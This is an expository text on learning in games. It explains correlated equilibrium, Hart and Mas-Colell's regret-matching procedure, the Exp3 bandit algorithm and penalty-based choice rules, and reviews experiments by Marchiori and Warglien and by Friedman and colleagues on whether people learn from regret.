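The game has two pure Nash equilibria, and in each, one player is tough and the other yields. In its mixed equilibrium, each player is tough half the time and earns 350 on average. A referee could instead pick one of the three outcomes other than mutual toughness, each with probability one third, and privately tell each player what to do.

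If the referee tells Row to be tough, Row knows that Column will yield, so she earns 600 by obeying and only 500 by yielding. If the referee tells her to yield, Column is equally likely to be tough or to yield. Row then expects (200 + 500)/2 = 350 from yielding and (100 + 600)/2 = 350 from being tough, so she has no reason to disobey. The same holds for Column. Each player earns about 433 on average, which is more than in the mixed equilibrium.

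A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over outcomes in which no player can gain by replacing one of her strategies with another every time she would play it. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which players choose independently. Players who have seen the same history can come to coordinate their choices through it, so the definition doesn't require a referee to assign strategies.

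To reach this set, Hart and Mas-Colell use a more detailed kind of regret. In the rock-paper-scissors record, suppose that Row's five rocks met three rocks and two papers. Those rounds earned her 8 points. Playing paper in them would have earned 13, and scissors 9. Divided by all ten rounds, her regret for having played rock is 0.5 relative to paper and 0.1 relative to scissors. A player then chooses as follows:

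1. She starts from the strategy *j* that she played in the last round.
2. For every other strategy *k*, she calculates how much higher her average payoff would have been if she had played *k* every time she played *j*. If the answer is negative, she counts it as zero.
3. She switches to *k* with a probability equal to this regret divided by a constant *H*.
4. Otherwise she plays *j* again. *H* must be large enough that she always has some chance of doing so.

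If *H* = 5 and Row has just played rock, she would play rock again 88% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 2%. A larger *H* would make her switch less often.

The chance of repeating *j* is essential. Hart and Mas-Colell give the example of two players who want to make the same choice but start with different ones. If both always switched when they felt regret, they would swap choices every round and never match. Because each sometimes repeats a choice, one eventually switches while the other doesn't, and they match.

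If every player follows this procedure, the frequencies of the outcomes converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies may keep moving, and play need not approach a Nash equilibrium. Unless the frequencies settle on a pure Nash equilibrium, they must leave the set infinitely often, although their distance from it shrinks to zero. If they stayed inside the set, all regrets would be zero and nobody would switch again, so play would settle on a single outcome.

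An opponent who knows that a player is using the procedure could keep her regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give another version that protects her against any opponent. In every round, she solves a set of equations for the long-run frequencies that her current switching probabilities would produce, and uses them as her probabilities of choosing each action. Hart and Mas-Colell prefer the simpler procedure as a description of unsophisticated behaviour.

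When players use the simplest version of regret matching, their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which a player must decide whether to follow the referee before hearing the advice. In a two-player zero-sum game, average payoffs still approach the value of the game, and each player's average strategy approaches equilibrium.

Designers of poker programs use this fact in counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies regret matching separately to each situation where a player may have to act. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) lists later variants, including some that use neural networks and one that learns to design such algorithms.

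### No regret from one's own payoffs

Regret matching requires knowing forgone payoffs, which the basic model doesn't use. A player can still avoid regret using only her past choices and the payoffs she received, if she corrects for how rarely she plays some strategies.

Suppose Row plays B with probability 0.1 and B's payoff is 1. In the basic model, she adds 1 to B's propensity when she plays B, so she adds an average of 0.1 per round. This is why B recovers so slowly after the reversal. If she instead divides the payoff by the probability of her choice, she adds 10 when she plays B and nothing otherwise, an average of 1 per round. Over many rounds, each strategy's total then estimates what it would have earned if she had always played it.

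Hart and Mas-Colell (2001), in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, applied this idea to their own procedure. Suppose Row plays rock with probability 0.6 and paper with probability 0.2, and in one round she plays paper and wins 3 points. To estimate what paper would have earned in place of rock, she multiplies her payoff by 0.6/0.2, which gives 9 points. She plays paper in a fifth of such rounds, so the estimate averages 1.8 points per round. This equals 0.6 × 3, which is what paper would earn if she played it in the rounds where she plays rock.

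She must also make occasional random choices, which become rarer over time, so that she keeps sampling every strategy. If every player follows this procedure and the frequencies of play settle on a distribution, that distribution is a correlated equilibrium. The players don't need to know their payoff tables, or even how many opponents they have. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the procedure as a form of reinforcement. It needs no more information than the basic model, so a lack of information cannot explain the basic model's failure in the reversal example.

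The best-known rule of this kind is Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) presented in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They studied a gambler choosing among slot machines and made no statistical assumptions about how the machines pay. The bonus rule for bandits with fixed odds needs such assumptions. It also involves no randomness, so an opponent who knew the rule could always make the chosen machine pay nothing.

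One version of Exp3 measures losses between 0 and 1 instead of payoffs. With *K* strategies, a round works as follows:

1. The player gives each strategy the weight exp(−λL_k), where L_k is its estimated total loss so far.
2. With probability γ she picks a strategy completely at random. Otherwise she picks one in proportion to the weights.
3. She divides the loss she suffers by the overall probability of the choice she made, and adds the result to that strategy's total.

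The random choices in the second step prevent any probability from becoming tiny. Without them, a strategy with a probability of 0.001 could add as much as 1,000 to its total when the player chose it, and a single unlucky round could outweigh a long history.

The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020) derive a limit of 3√(K*n* ln K) on her expected regret after *n* rounds, with λ = √(ln K/(K*n*)) and γ = Kλ. For two strategies and a million rounds, this is about 3,500 points, or 0.0035 per round. In the longest reversal example, which lasts 11 million rounds, the limit is about 12,000 points, while the basic model's regret is about nine million.

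This version requires her to know *n* in advance, because λ and γ depend on it. The guarantee is also weaker than that of the best bandit rules against fixed odds, whose loss grows only logarithmically in *n*. A player who saw every forgone payoff could do better by a factor of about √K, which is small with two strategies and larger with many.

### Scores and penalties

Exp3 combines estimated totals with the exponential choice rule. Funai's results on forgone payoffs imply that proportional choice would not work, even with perfect estimates. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a general way to turn such totals, which they call scores, into choices. The player picks the probabilities that maximize her expected score minus a penalty that grows as she concentrates on fewer strategies. According to the survey *Regret, equilibrium, and learning in games*, this penalty encourages exploration and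 prevents overcommitment to poor choices.

With two strategies, let *z* be A's lead over B in score, and let *p* be the probability of choosing A. If the penalty is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the best *p* satisfies ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *z*, which is the exponential rule with λ = 1. If the penalty is ½[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²], the best *p* is ½ + *z*/2, or 1 once *z* exceeds 1.

| A's lead in score | Probability of A, logarithmic penalty | Probability of A, quadratic penalty |
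|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 |

The probability of playing a dominated strategy shrinks exponentially under the logarithmic penalty but never reaches zero. Under the quadratic penalty, the player drops such a strategy completely after a finite time. She can return to it if its score recovers, whereas the cutoff in Roth and Erev's model removes a strategy for good. But if she sees only her own payoffs, she must keep exploring.

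In continuous time, the no-regret property of the exponential rule has a short proof. Let Y_k be the score of strategy *k*, and let

W = (1/λ) · ln Σexp(λY_k).

*W* starts at (ln K)/λ, rises at exactly the rate at which the player earns, and is never lower than the highest score. Her earnings therefore never fall more than (ln K)/λ behind those of the best fixed strategy. For two strategies and λ = 1, her regret is at most about 0.69 points. When she plays in separate rounds, she can react to each payoff only in the next round, so λ has to be small if there are many rounds.

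Joon Kwon and Mertikopoulos extended the no-regret result from the exponential rule to the whole family of penalties. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) shows that average regret still goes to zero when the player observes payoffs with random errors, however large. Large errors would slow her learning, though.

The exponential rule in continuous time produces the replicator dynamics, and the basic model's average path follows a slowed version of the same equation. Yet the exponential rule has bounded regret, while the basic model can lose almost everything after a reversal. The difference comes from the basic model's division by the propensity sum *S*, which also lets it reproduce the power law of practice. The same proof applies to the average path if each payoff is first divided by the current value of *S*, but the guarantee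 then covers these reduced payoffs instead of the player's actual earnings. In the reversal example, if *T* is a million, a payoff of 1 counts as 1/2 in the first round but only about one millionth in the second phase.

### Whether people respond to regret

A rule can have a good guarantee and still describe people poorly. *Predicting Human Interactive Learning by Regret-Driven Neural Networks* (Marchiori and Warglien, 2008) tested whether adding regret to a learning model helps predict human play. It modeled each player as a very simple neural network with an input for every payoff in the table, including the opponent's, and an output for each action.

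After each round, the network's connections change to make the action that would have been best more likely. The change is proportional to regret, defined as the difference between the best possible payoff in that round and the payoff received. In the Green and Red game described earlier, a player who earned 3 with Green when Red would have earned 5 has a regret of 2.

In the regret network, a payoff of 6 changes nothing, because it was the best she could have done. In the basic model with the smallest payoff subtracted, the reverse is true, and only a payoff of 6 changes her propensities after she chooses Green.

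Marchiori and Warglien used 21 games from published experiments, each with a single mixed equilibrium and at least 100 rounds. Seventeen were constant-sum. They predicted play in each game using parameters fitted to the other 20. Normalised fictitious play, which also uses forgone payoffs, had the lowest mean squared deviation (×100), at 0.50. A regret network with one parameter scored 0.78, and one with no fitted parameters scored 0.86.

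The other six predictions scored between 1.07 and 2.74. They came from the basic reinforcement model, a later reinforcement model, self-tuning EWA, a network without regret, Nash equilibrium and random choice. Typical errors were about 7 percentage points for normalised fictitious play, 9 for the two regret networks, and 10 to 17 for the rest.

The network without regret is the clearest evidence that regret itself helped, because its feedback left out only that term. The high rank of normalised fictitious play is less secure. Marchiori and Warglien note that it had done no better than reinforcement on ten of the same games when its parameters came from other data. They count it as a regret-based model, although it works by forming beliefs. The comparison therefore supports models that use forgone payoffs in some way, but gives little evidence about which way is right. Marchiori and Warglien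 (2011) later found that the networks' main advantage was in capturing how people react when a game's payoffs change.

The regret in these networks also differs from the regret in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorems. In the networks, each payoff is compared with the best reply in that round alone, whereas regret matching compares a player's payoffs over the whole history with what another strategy would have earned. Friedman and colleagues tested this second kind of regret more directly, with 274 participants who played either Chicken or a game with three strategies. Each participant played eight series of 50 paid rounds, with one partner per series.

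The screen showed a bar for each action. In the counterfactual condition, the bars compared the average payoff from the player's current action with what each alternative would have earned in the same rounds. In the average condition, they showed what each action had earned on average when the player chose it, which she could work out from her own payoffs. Some participants saw little besides the bars, while others also saw their payoff table and their partner's choices.

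Friedman and colleagues found that in seven of the eight conditions, participants were more likely to switch to an action when the screen showed a larger advantage for it. When participants had little other information, they responded about twice as strongly to the counterfactual bars as to the average bars in the three-strategy game, and about four times as strongly in Chicken.

The exception was Chicken with full information and counterfactual bars, where both players yielded in 58% of rounds although the bars favoured being tough against a partner who yields. These pairs evidently saw the benefit of cooperating, which regret matching does not account for.

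In all eight conditions, participants also responded to negative regret, the amount by which an alternative would have been worse. Regret matching ignores this amount because the player never switches to a worse alternative. In three of the four conditions of the three-strategy game, participants responded less to negative regret than to positive regret.

In the three-strategy game, three of the nine outcomes pay both players nothing, and the other six pay one player 100 and the opponent 200. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose completely at random, which leaves them with nothing in a third of rounds. A correlated equilibrium can avoid the zero-payoff outcomes altogether. Pairs with the counterfactual bars and little other information earned nothing in only 15% of rounds, and pairs with the average bars in 21%.

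Play near a correlated equilibrium does not show that people learn from regret. In Friedman and colleagues' simulations, simulated players who compared only the average payoffs they had received from each action avoided the zero-payoff outcomes almost completely. The switching data are better evidence, but the software had done the calculations. The data therefore show that people use information about regret when someone provides it, but not how far they work it out for themselves.
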